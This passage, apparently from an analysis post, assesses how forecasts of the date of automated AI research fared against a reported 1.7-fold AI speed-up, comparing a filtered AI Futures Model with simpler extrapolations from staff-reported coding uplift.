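| Uplift per ECI point | The contribution of each point keeps growing as it has recently | July or December 2027 |
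| Davidson's toy model | Software feedback is strong enough for an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The model is right, and AI's speed-up in November is 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

The date extrapolated from uplift per ECI point depends on how much AI contributed a year ago, which is uncertain. The date is December if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and five months earlier, in July, if AI contributed almost nothing.

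The forecasters got the February date without changing the model, by discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. This is a standard way to use new evidence, but here the result depends on futures that were very unlikely under the model. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later. If the model is wrong, the remaining futures still contain its mistake.

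Lifland and colleagues looked for wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what caused the miss.

### Did the simpler methods do better?

The simple extrapolations in the November post are not evidence that simple methods predicted the acceleration, because the forecasters made them after METR had reported it. The relevant evidence is what simple methods implied before that report.

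Kokotajlo's three-number method did not predict it either. His August estimates imply that AI would make programmers about 2.5 times as fast by mid-November. By the reasoning Cotra applied to METR's report, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a nearly sixfold uplift in research labour. Programmers probably gain more from AI than researchers do in their other work, so the method's estimate of 2.5 was much too low.

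Extrapolating from the coding uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would have worked better. It had risen from 1.25-fold to fourfold by April. After allowing for an unusually good new model, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the gain (the uplift minus one) was doubling about every three and a half months. Extending this trend for seven months gives a thirteenfold uplift in November, close to the twelvefold productivity increase that staff reported then. But without the allowance, the same calculation gives 37-fold. The agreement also shows only that later self-reports can be predicted from earlier ones.

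Kokotajlo reasonably discounted those reports because METR's studies had found much smaller gains. He started from a twofold uplift rather than a fourfold one and assumed slower growth. The full model used similar estimates, so at least part of its error may come from those inputs rather than from how it modeled feedback. If so, a simpler model with the same inputs would also have been wrong, and measuring uplift more accurately would have helped more than improving the equations.

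The miss also shows that the model's range was too narrow. A forecast with so many guessed parameters should have given an acceleration this large more than a 4% chance, especially since AI progress had already exceeded so many forecasts that year.

A cognitive scaling model has not yet shown an advantage over simple extrapolation for forecasting the date of SAR. After SAR, simple extrapolation has little data to use, because research staff cannot report how much they gain from an AI that has replaced them, and automation levels stop being informative when they reach 100%. Even Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds. That is an assumption about how smarter AI affects research, which forecasters must make either explicitly in a model or implicitly.

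The November forecasts differ enough to test soon. The extrapolation from reported uplift gives mid-2028 and the filtered model gives February 2027, so the extrapolation will look better if Anthropic and its rivals still need their human researchers at the end of 2027. Neither model's implications for superintelligence can be tested until SAR exists.
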